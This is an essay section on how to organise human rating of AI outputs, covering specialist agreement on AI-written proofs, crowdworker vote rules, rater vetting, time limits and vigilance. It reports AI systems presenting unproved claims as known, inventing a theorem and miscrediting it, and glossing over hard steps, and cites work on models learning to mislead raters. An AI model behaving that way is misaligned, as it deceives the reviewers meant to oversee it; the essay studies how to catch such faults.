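Skill at solving problems need not carry over to grading solutions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) cite a Google model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. People may differ from models in this respect, but the 65% and 34% are still poor estimates of how many flawed answers specialists and outsiders would catch. An organiser who needs those catch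 rates will have to plant errors and count how many each group finds.

### How far specialists agree on AI-written proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and according to Harvard FAS, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's First Proof attempts seemed likely to be correct until expert and community criticism led to a reassessment.

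*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how 30 referees, three for each of ten problems, graded 39 proofs from four AI systems. The organisers recruited the referees from names suggested by the people who wrote the problems. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection, giving most weight to correctness. Editors then combined the recommendations into one verdict per proof. They judged 5 proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

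The written summaries describe two clear splits. On one proof, both referees thought the mathematics was right, but one asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to follow, while the other considered the proof essentially flawless. On another, the referees agreed that there was a serious gap but debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The AI system had presented an unproved claim as a known fact and cited references that didn't support it. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. One referee of a third proof also hesitated between major revisions and rejection. No summary describes a proof that one referee passed and another failed.

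The conditions helped produce this impressive agreement. The referees worked at the same two-day meeting and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, though they had instructions to judge for themselves. Some decisions were also easy, because at least five of the rejected submissions included a statement by the AI system that its proof was incomplete. The project had no gold labels apart from the referees' own verdicts, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it. One referee who passed a proof as essentially flawless warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

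The errors the referees caught show why the project needed people from the right field. One system, asked whether a random process settles into a single long-run pattern, cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, a weaker technical condition. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that distinction. All three referees rejected the proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Another system invented a theorem that matched the problem almost exactly and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. A patient outsider able to read the statement could have caught this error by opening that paper and finding no such theorem.

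Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI systems treated routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes saying that it followed from standard arguments. Non-specialists who check the lines they can follow will find them correct and may therefore trust the rest.

When a referee wasn't sure whether an error called for minor or major revisions, the editors asked whether a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the error was minor. A question like this is easier to apply consistently than a scale from "slight" to "severe", and it would work for legal or medical answers with little change.

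Specialists can agree with one another and still miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that checks proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Outside experts confirmed them after OSVerify pointed them out, and the main conclusions survived revision. Confirming an error is much easier than finding it, so specialists may be valuable partly for judging objections that other people or AI systems raise.

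The proofs have changed since June. In the third batch, released on October 14, 2026, the best of five systems had 9 of 10 proofs counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems and scoring differed from June's, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches. It notes that a proof with minor, easily corrected errors could still count as correct. But a referee of the best systems' work now has to look for the occasional flawed proof among mostly sound ones, which is a different job from sorting the June submissions.

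### Can several crowdworkers replace one specialist?

Crowdworkers cost less than specialists. Whether three crowdworkers can do the work of one specialist depends on how the organiser combines their verdicts, and even more on whether the three miss the same errors.

Suppose each crowdworker catches 40% of a certain kind of error, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three rejects a flawed answer if all three catch the error (0.4³, or 6.4%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 28.8%). The total is about 35%, which is worse than a single crowdworker. Majority voting catches more errors than a single rater only when each rater is more likely than not to catch them.

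The alternative is to reject an answer if any of the three raters objects. The chance that all three miss an error is 0.6³, or 22%, so this rule catches 78% of errors. But the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, because a sound answer must now be accepted by all three raters. Barkallah and colleagues apply the same rule to repeated runs of an AI proof checker, and point out that another run can only add objections. Extra runs therefore tend to catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

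With more raters, an organiser can choose a rule in between, such as rejecting an answer when two of five or two of seven object. The last column of the table shows the catch rate when the crowdworkers share a blind spot. It assumes that they all miss the same half of the errors and that each has an 80% chance of catching any error in the other half, so each person still catches 40% overall.

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Sound answers rejected | Flawed answers caught, independent misses | Flawed answers caught, shared blind spot |
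|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker objects | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| At least two of three object | 3% | 35% | 45% |
| Any one of three objects | 27% | 78% | 50% |
| At least two of five object | 8% | 66% | 50% |
| At least two of seven object | 15% | 84% | 50% |

If crowdworkers miss errors independently of one another, seven of them come close to a good specialist who catches 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate. The specialist would still be the better buy at less than seven times a crowdworker's price. If the crowdworkers all miss the same errors, paying for more of them won't raise the catch rate above 50%.

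Real crowds lie somewhere between these two columns, and Hartmann's data show roughly where. He combined the votes of the local students and the self-declared specialists, who were individually right about 70% of the time on average, with at least eight people voting on each comment. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote should have been right more than 90% of the time, but it was right 86.2% of the time. That is a large gain over one person, but many of the remaining mistakes were shared. Some came from the instructions, which classed "everyone" as plural, although many participants had learned to read it as a general statement about any person. Kumar and colleagues found less benefit, as the average of several crowdworkers' ratings was still further from the experts' ratings than those were from each other.

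An organiser can measure how much crowdworkers' misses overlap by giving several of them the same seeded errors. If each catches 40% and any one of three catches close to 78%, their misses are nearly independent and adding more crowdworkers will help. If three together catch little more than one does, the money is better spent on someone with different knowledge. The organiser should test each kind of error separately, since crowdworkers' misses may overlap very little on visible errors and almost completely on errors that take specialist knowledge to spot.

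Crowdworkers can also screen answers for a specialist. If 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed and the specialist reads only those that at least one of three crowdworkers objects to, the specialist reads about 374, assuming the crowdworkers' misses are independent. If the specialist catches 80% of the flawed answers they read and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, the two stages together catch 63% of the errors and reject under 3% of the sound answers. Without screening, the specialist would catch 80% and reject 10%. Screening costs less overall if a specialist rating costs more than about 4.8 times as much as a crowd rating.

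That calculation overestimates how many knowledge errors the two-stage design catches. If crowdworkers share the blind spot shown in the table, they would send only half of the flawed answers to the specialist, who would then catch about 40% of the original errors, no more than a single crowdworker would. In subjects where knowledge errors do the most harm, such as medicine or law, it makes more sense to send every answer to a specialist and have crowdworkers check tone, relevance and instruction-following.

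### Verifying expertise

Recent comparisons give little support to the cheapest filters for choosing crowdworkers. Ticking a box for English-language skills made no difference in Hartmann's study, and selecting workers with high approval rates did not produce attentive checkers in Schmidtová and colleagues' study. An approval rate mostly reflects how often earlier clients accepted someone's work, and those clients may not have checked it.

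First Proof relied on personal recommendation, which suits a field small enough for its members to know each other's work. In larger fields, an organiser can check degrees, licences or employment, as long as the credential matches the subject of the outputs. A physics degree, for example, is weak evidence that someone can judge a proof in metric geometry. Even a well-matched credential doesn't show that its holder will catch errors in fluent model-written text, so the organiser still needs to test raters on outputs from the subject with deliberately inserted errors.

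Short trials let through too many non-specialists. Suppose one applicant in twenty is a specialist who catches 80% of seeded knowledge errors, while the rest catch 40%. On a trial with ten flawed answers and a pass mark of seven, 88% of the specialists pass, as do about 5% of the non-specialists. Non-specialists still make up 54% of those who pass, because far more of them apply. With twenty flawed answers and a pass mark of fourteen, 91% of the specialists pass but fewer than 1% of the non-specialists, who then make up about 12% of those who pass. Checking credentials first has a similar effect, because it raises the share of specialists among those who take the trial.

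Like any seeded test, the trial should include some sound answers and require raters to give a reason for each rejection. The organiser should also keep the items secret and replace them occasionally.

Applicants may also paste the items into a model. The best model in Hartmann's study labelled 94.5% of the comments correctly, more than all but one of the 73 people, so anyone who secretly used it would have appeared to be an excellent linguist. It is harder to rely on a model in a short live conversation where the applicant explains why an answer is wrong and responds to a follow-up question. For continuing work, occasional seeded errors show whether the person who passed the trial is still doing the rating.

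Selecting people by performance may produce a different workforce from selecting them by background. Hartmann took the local students and the self-declared specialists, excluded those who did worst on comments that required looking up the context, and kept the better half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%. Eighteen were crowdworkers, and only two were from the group of seven local students. The average is somewhat inflated because he chose and scored people on the same task. Even so, an open pool can contain capable people whom a credential check would exclude, and a good trial is a way to find them.

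### Letting raters skip

Even a verified specialist will see answers outside their field. If the form offers only "approve" and "reject", a rater who can't judge the content has to guess or go by how the answer reads. One of the raters who accepted the cell-division error had said they lacked the knowledge to judge it, but their verdict still counted as an approval. An option to skip for lack of expertise prevents this, though in December 2024 Google removed that option for many of the contractors who rate its Gemini models.

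How the organiser handles skipped answers matters as much as whether raters can skip. Suppose 100 flawed answers contain 60 visible errors, of which a rater catches 70%, and 40 knowledge errors, of which the rater catches 10%. Without skipping, the rater catches 46. If the rater skips 30 of the answers with knowledge errors, they catch 43 of the remaining 70, and their miss rate falls from 54% to 39%, even though they are no better at spotting errors. If a specialist who catches 80% then rates the 30 skipped answers, the two of them catch 67 of the 100. If the organiser discards the skipped answers instead, the rater's miss rate is still 39%, but the model gets less feedback on the subjects in which non-specialists can't correct it.

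When a rater skips a comparison because they can't judge it, the organiser should pass it to someone who can, with a note of what knowledge was missing. The organiser should also record "I can't judge this" separately from a tie, which means that the two answers are equally good. A rater may know that two answers about contract law are equally polished without knowing whether either is correct.

Raters will also skip too often if skipping has no penalty, and too rarely if it looks like failure. A scoring rule can set the balance. In First Proof's third batch, the organisers scored proofs from −1 to 1 and gave zero to a system that declined a problem, so submitting a bad proof could be worse than submitting none. The same scores wouldn't discourage guessing among raters who choose between "approve" and "reject". If sound and flawed answers are equally common, a rater who guesses is right half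 the time, so with +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, guessing averages zero, the same as skipping. If a wrong verdict loses 3 points instead, skipping is better whenever the rater's chance of being right is below 75%.

A skip option works only for raters who recognise when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Those who saw validation in a dismissive reply had no reason to think they were missing anything. Organisers should therefore sort answers by subject before anyone rates them, and send those that need specialist knowledge to people who have it. Raters can then skip any answers that were sorted wrongly, such as the answer to a cooking question that depends on a drug interaction.

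## Setting the time allowed for each rating

Even a rater with the right knowledge needs time to use it. Most people would have to redo the sum to catch the mistake about the loan, and an answer with ten such figures takes ten sums to check. An organiser can work out the minimum time for an item from its length and the number of checks it needs. The benefit of allowing more time is harder to estimate, because few researchers have had people judge the same model outputs under different time limits.

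### The minimum for one item

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, two 500-word answers take about 4.2 minutes to read once. If they contain ten claims that need checking and each check takes a minute, the rater needs about 14 minutes. As a formula,

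minimum minutes = words / 238 + number of checks × minutes per check.

| Item | Claims to check | Reading only | Reading and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 100-word answers | 2 | 0.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Two 500-word answers | 10 | 4.2 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| One 3,000-word report | 40 | 12.6 minutes | 52.6 minutes |

These figures leave out reading the prompt, going back to compare the two answers, and writing a reason for the verdict. They also depend on reading speed. Brysbaert puts most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute for non-fiction, so the two 500-word answers would take most raters between 3.3 and 5.7 minutes to read. The minute per check is the least certain number. Redoing a sum on a calculator takes seconds, while checking whether a court case supports the claim it is cited for could take half an hour. An organiser can get a better figure by timing a few careful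 people on a sample of the checks.

Reading time alone can help identify verdicts made too quickly for a full reading. *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024) asked 44 teachers of the programming language Java to rank hints for beginners who were stuck. Language models had written some of the hints and experienced teachers had written the others. The best hints were 80 to 160 words long. Reading two hints of that length takes 40 to 80 seconds, not counting time spent on the student's code, so a judge who chose between them in 15 seconds would not have read both properly.

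Brown and colleagues also found that a hint's length and reading level mattered more to its rank than several features of its teaching method. Hurried raters could produce that result, since they can judge length and reading level at a glance. But short, simple hints may in fact be better for beginners, and we can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

Cutting the time allowed saves less money than it appears to, because the rater has to read the answers before checking anything. Suppose reading takes 4 minutes, one of the ten claims is wrong, and the rater checks claims in random order, one per minute, until the time runs out.

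| Time budget | Items per hour | Chance of finding the wrong claim | Wrong claims found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 9 minutes | 6.7 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 14 minutes | 4.3 | 100% | 4.3 |

Raters allowed 14 minutes per item find more than three times as many errors per paid hour as raters allowed 5 minutes, even though they complete far fewer items. With 5 minutes, raters spend four-fifths of their paid time reading.

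A good rater, though, starts with the claims that look doubtful instead of checking at random. If the three most doubtful claims include the wrong one 60% of the time, a 7-minute limit finds about 5.1 errors an hour, more than the full 14 minutes would, but misses 40% of the errors. The shorter limit therefore suits an organiser who wants the most errors found for the money, while a low miss rate would still require paying for 14 minutes.

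### Which errors extra minutes help with

People who decide faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A common description of it comes from Wickelgren's *Speed-accuracy tradeoff and information processing dynamics* (1977). It uses d′, the measure of how well a rater tells flawed answers from sound ones:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)), for any time t longer than δ.

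Until time δ, the rater can only guess. After that, d′ rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling, λ. The constant τ determines how fast it rises, and τ minutes after δ the rater is 63% of the way to the ceiling. Psychologists mostly fitted this curve to decisions that take seconds or less, so its shape is likely but untested for rating.

The three kinds of error would have different curves. Suppose a crowdworker starts to notice visible errors after 1 minute, with a τ of 2 minutes and a ceiling of 2.5. Checkable errors have the same ceiling, but the rater needs 4 minutes of reading before the first check, and τ is 5 minutes. Knowledge errors have the same timing as visible ones, but a ceiling of only 0.4.

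| d′ after | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Checkable errors | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge errors | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from what each kind of error requires. With a neutral threshold for objecting, a rater given 15 minutes instead of 5 would catch 87% of checkable errors rather than 59%, and the false alarm rate would fall from 41% to 13%. The next 15 minutes add little. For knowledge errors, only a different rater or better help can raise the ceiling, however much time is allowed. For example, the outsiders who answered GPQA's science questions did only a little better than guessing, even with half an hour and a search engine.

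Raters can catch some knowledge errors by looking things up, but only if they suspect the right thing. For example, a rater who doubts that "BVI" stands for "Boundary Value Problem" in an answer about helicopter noise can check it in a minute or two. Allowing time for that check doesn't help if the rater never doubts the term.

A shortage of time may also change how readily raters object. A rater who has found nothing wrong when time runs out will probably approve the answer, which raises the miss rate. But the crowdworkers who checked hotel summaries seem to have raised false alarms about facts they couldn't find quickly. Which error hurried raters make more often probably depends on whether the instructions ask them to find faults or to confirm facts, so an organiser who shortens a time limit should watch both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

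### Experiments with different time limits

The most useful recent experiment used documents written for a test, not model outputs. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 people to act as city council members. A company that had contaminated the city's water was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision. Most also had an AI chatbot for some or all of that time; 103 had none.

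Afterwards, the participants saw the documents' titles and said how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it took. Those without a chatbot made 36.9% of these judgments correctly after 10 minutes and 45.3%, still less than half, after 30. For trustworthiness alone, the share rose from 35.3% to 44.3%. Across all the conditions, the effect of time was highly statistically significant.

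That gain of about 8 points may not reflect better judgment. Participants could mark a document as unread, which the researchers scored as wrong, so some people may have gained points just by reading more documents. The gain still matters to an organiser, because a rater who hasn't read a passage will miss the errors in it. The answer key is also debatable. It marks a newspaper's account of a heated public meeting as untrustworthy and the company's own leaked estimate of the clean-up cost as trustworthy. Some of the "wrong" answers may have come from people who thought about this and disagreed, and more time would not have changed their minds.

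Among participants who wrote their essays without a chatbot, those given 30 minutes made 5.1 valid arguments on average, and those given 10 made 3.0. The difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer also grew, from 2.5 to 4.4, so on balance almost all the additional arguments supported the side the writer already favoured. A rater who picks answer A after a quick read could likewise spend extra time collecting reasons why A is better. Asking raters to look for the worst fault in the answer they prefer might help, though Zhi and colleagues did not test that.

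The extra 20 minutes raised essay scores by 1.2 points for people who had the chatbot throughout, compared with 3.0 for people without it and 3.9 for those who received it only in the final third of the session. People who had the chatbot from the start also developed hardly any more arguments of their own when they had longer. Rating differs from essay writing, but this is a reason to let raters reach a first verdict before they see an AI's comments, especially if the organiser is paying for long sessions with each item.

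Shorter limits sometimes do no harm. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, had crowdworkers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with and without time limits, and compared their judgments with those of professional assessors. Limiting the time improved quality, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A time limit may help by keeping people from getting distracted.

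The result applies to judgments that a person can make by skimming. A rater can see that a document about the history of bicycles is irrelevant to a search for tax advice without verifying its claims. Crowdworkers rating supportive conversations also came closest to the experts on relevance. A short limit is therefore reasonable when raters judge relevance, tone or whether an answer has the requested five items. The experiment does not support a 30-second limit on judging whether an answer is true, since a relevant document can be full of mistakes.

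Few experiments have varied the time limit for people judging model outputs. Zhi and colleagues mention two on time pressure and AI recommendations, but those measured whether people agreed with a recommendation when choosing between fixed options. Studies of raters usually set a single limit. For example, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed 3 minutes for an answer about a reading passage and 10 for a program. Such a study measures the miss rate at that limit, so any estimate of how much a longer limit would have reduced it is a guess.

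An appendix to OpenAI's study of code review has the same limitation. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two model-written solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to identify the correct one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Model-written critiques did not help them significantly, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. The study did not test a 60-minute limit, but letting the contractors run the two programs would very likely have helped more than another 40 minutes of reading. An organiser should consider such tools before paying for more time.

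### Fifty minutes of code review

The main experiment in the same study shows that a long time budget can achieve little. McAleese and colleagues drew contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Each reviewed answers, mostly Python code, in which other contractors had planted bugs, and then wrote a critique listing the problems. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

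The contractors took a median of about 50 minutes over each critique. Most of the programs were short, so reading them once took very little of that time. Even so, the contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt or CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The paper shows the three catch rates as bars without giving the numbers, and calls the models' lead substantial. If anything, the choice of bugs put the models at a disadvantage, because the people who planted the bugs tried to find ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

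McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see what had gone wrong. They give three explanations, in order of importance:

1. The contractors made fewer comments than the models.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were just very hard to spot.

The order is the researchers' opinion after reading the critiques, and they don't estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

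The first explanation is the most interesting for setting a time limit, because 50 minutes is long enough to write many more comments than the contractors did. They may have stopped looking after finding one or two problems, or noticed others but thought them too minor or doubtful to mention. More time would not have changed either habit, but a form with questions about specific kinds of fault might have. Scientists given a list of questions similarly found made-up citations that they had overlooked.

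But longer lists of problems also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. The AI critics produced more of both than people did. Part of their lead therefore came from flagging problems more readily rather than from better judgment about which problems were real. The paper doesn't report catch rates and false alarms in a form that shows how large that part is.

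One of the paper's examples shows why a slow review can miss a knowledge error. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. This works for ordinary files, but a path in another folder called "/safedir2" begins with the same characters, so the function would open files there too. CriticGPT pointed this out. A programmer who has seen the problem before needs a few seconds to spot it, while one who hasn't could test the code on sensible examples for an hour without finding it.

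The contractors could decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. So they rarely declined because they didn't know a library, even though the researchers judged such gaps in knowledge to be a common reason for missed bugs. The contractors may not have realised what they were missing, or they may have assumed that 50 minutes with a manual would be enough.

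More time alone also doesn't help raters catch bugs that depend on the rest of a program. In a December 2025 post about a newer AI code reviewer, OpenAI describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. The newer reviewer can access the whole code repository and run the code, and OpenAI considers both necessary. The same applies to human raters. Someone who sees only the changed lines can't discover that a function elsewhere relies on the old behaviour, however much time they have.

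### Five minutes to check a specialist's answer

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models, is a well-documented case of specialists approving answers with limited checking. People wrote the answers, so the case concerns reviewing in general, not the particular difficulty of reviewing fluent model-written text. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. A $500,000 prize fund offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

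Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not have to verify the full accuracy of a question's rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. If the models failed, the question went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the field, along with the official answer and a rationale explaining it. Each question had one to three reviews, and contributors revised their questions in response. Organisers and reviewers then selected the final set in a second round.

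In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, audited the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Its experts, using its own AI tools, found published evidence that directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. For example, the official answer to one question is that a single-dose ampoule can be used for one hour after it is opened in a sterile environment. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard as allowing one hour for vials but requiring ampoules to be used at once. A widely available set of slides can suggest that the hour applies to both, so a reviewer who spent five minutes on this question might well have found the slides and approved the answer.

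Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, then ran their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% seems to come from how each group counted. When Phan and colleagues flagged every question on which even one expert dissented, a method they regard as close to FutureHouse's, their figure rose to 25%. As with crowdworkers, flagging an answer on a single objection catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Disagreement also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, and Phan and colleagues point out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

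Nobody has compared questions reviewed under the five-minute rule with questions reviewed more slowly, so we can't tell how many of these errors the rule explains. FutureHouse blames the incentive to write questions that models fail. Models easily "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, because a correct response is marked as incorrect. This effect could be large. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 questions went on to the reviewers. If each attempt had been a separate question, 5% of them had wrong official answers, and the models "failed" all of those, then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have had wrong answers before review.

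If that is roughly what happened, the errors came from the filter, and reviewers working quickly missed many of them. The same can happen when human raters see only the items an AI judge couldn't settle. These items need more time than the project's average item, but they won't get it if the organiser sets one limit for everything.

More thorough checking could have been practical if the organisers had saved it for the end. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 questions takes about 1,080 hours of specialists' time, and spending half an hour on each would take 6,500. But spending half an hour on each of the 2,500 questions in the final set would take only 1,250 hours. A project can therefore use a quick review to discard unclear or uninteresting items and a slow one to verify those it means to keep, in about twice the time the quick review takes alone.

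Specialists took much longer, over an hour per comparison on average, in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). GDPval tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering plans. Specialists from each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and two specialists agreed 71% of the time.

The 71% agreement rate is better evidence about the task than about the value of an hour's review. It has two possible explanations. The first is that every comparison has a correct winner and each specialist independently picks it with the same probability p. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71% when p is about 82%. In that case the specialists are fairly accurate and disagree only when one of them makes a mistake. The second is that two competent lawyers, given an hour each, want different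 things from a contract, and more time wouldn't bring them to agree. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't give a miss rate in either case. Seeding errors in some of the documents would have shown how many faults a specialist catches in an hour.

### Finding the right limit for a project

Since so few experiments apply directly, an organiser has to test time limits on the project's own items. Zhi and colleagues first ran a pilot in which 60 people did the task with no limit and took 20 minutes on average. In further pilots, people felt rushed at 10 minutes and unhurried at 30. This is a sensible way to choose limits to compare, but if people skip checks in the untimed pilot, their average time will be too short, so the organiser should compare it with the minimum from the formula.

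The next step is to seed some items with errors and assign each item a time limit at random, which spreads the hard items across the limits. If raters choose how long to take, slow verdicts can look less accurate than quick ones even when extra time helps, because hard items take longer and also cause more mistakes.

Detecting a small gain requires a large test. With around 290 seeded errors at each of two limits, the 95% interval for the difference in catch rates is about 8 points either way, which is roughly the improvement that Zhi and colleagues saw from tripling the time. It makes sense to seed mostly checkable errors, which a longer limit is most likely to help raters catch, and a smaller number of visible and knowledge errors. If the longer limit doesn't improve the catch rate for knowledge errors, as expected, the organiser can spend the money on specialists instead.

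A strict time limit on every item suits batches whose items are similar in length and difficulty, such as short answers judged for relevance. For anything else, it works better to set an average time across the batch, or to calculate a limit for each item from its length and the claims in it. If half the items need 6 minutes and the other half need 22, the average is 14. A form that closes after 14 minutes will cut raters off in the middle of every hard item, even though they finish the easy ones early. Raters who are given an average of 14 minutes across the batch can check everything in the same total time.

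Whatever the limit, the form should let raters report that they ran out of time. Otherwise someone who has checked four claims out of ten must choose between approving and rejecting, and the record won't show that the other six went unchecked. These reports are also an easy way to find items for which the limit is too short. The organiser can then return those items with more time, or pass the list of unchecked claims to a second rater, who doesn't have to repeat the first four checks.

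A recorded time that is too short is easier to interpret than a long one. A rater who gives a verdict on two 500-word answers after 40 seconds has almost certainly not read them. A rater who takes 25 minutes may have spent all of it checking, or may have read for 5 minutes and then taken a phone call. Asking raters to write down the source or calculation behind each check gives better evidence of what they did, but it also takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each of ten checks, the 14-minute item takes about 17 minutes, and the organiser should allow for the extra time so that raters don't cut back on checking.

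## Limiting fatigue and inattention over a session

A rater with enough time for each item may still use that time less well at the end of a session than at the start. Tiredness builds up over hours, but vigilance, the readiness to notice an occasional signal, can fall within half an hour if the search is monotonous. People also miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they are well rested. Breaks help with tiredness and vigilance but do little to prevent the misses caused by rarity, which matter more as models improve and flawed answers become rarer.

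### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes sessions of one hour, two hours, and two half-hours separated by a 30-minute break. Detection fell sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but people who took the break recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour. Across later studies, at least half of the eventual decline came in the first 15 minutes.

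Mackworth also found that warning people to be especially alert at a certain point made no difference, but a phone call after an hour improved detection. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A pause is therefore likely to help raters more than a reminder to concentrate.

The half-hour figure doesn't apply directly to reading, because a skipped step is over in a second but a rater can go back to a wrong sum. More complex tasks have given mixed results. In some experiments, people watched many sources for hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 48 men watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, performance did not decline with 4 or 8 targets on the screen. But in another experiment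 in the National Academies chapter, people watching three displays at once got worse almost immediately. The rating work most like Mackworth's clock is probably a long series of quick approve-or-reject verdicts on similar short answers.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial baggage scans for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Mackworth's skips were just as rare, at 12 in 1,200 steps, so his results may partly reflect the same effect.

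*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report them (a higher criterion, c), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. This shift was not reliably smaller among professional radiologists and baggage screeners than among novices, so hiring specialists is unlikely to solve the problem. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

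The shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If 98 answers in 100 are sound, such feedback mostly confirms approvals, and the rater comes to expect no errors. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes become stricter as one category gets rarer. A rater who hardly ever sees a serious error might start rejecting answers for trivial ones. Rating involves both searching and sorting, and raters seldom learn the correct verdict, so it isn't obvious whether they will become more lenient or stricter.

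Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This is easier to reconcile with Caruso and colleagues' result than it seems because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, someone who isn't paying attention reports neither real targets nor imaginary ones, which can look like a change of criterion.

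A rater who catches 80% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. If the same rater approves a quarter of the answers unread, the rates fall to 60% and 7.5%. The calculated d′ drops to 1.69 and c rises to 0.59, although the rater judges the answers they do read just as before. A few blatant seeded errors can help distinguish inattention from reluctance to reject, because a reluctant rater will still reject an answer that names Rome as the capital of France, while one who isn't reading will approve it.

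### What rarity means for a better model

Suppose a better model reduces the number of flawed answers in 1,000 from 200 to 20. At a miss rate of 30%, raters would approve 6 flawed answers instead of 60. If the miss rate doubled because errors were now rare, they would approve 12, which is still far fewer than 60. But they would catch only 8 of the 20 flawed answers. An organiser who had measured the miss rate on a test where half the answers were flawed might have expected them to catch 14.

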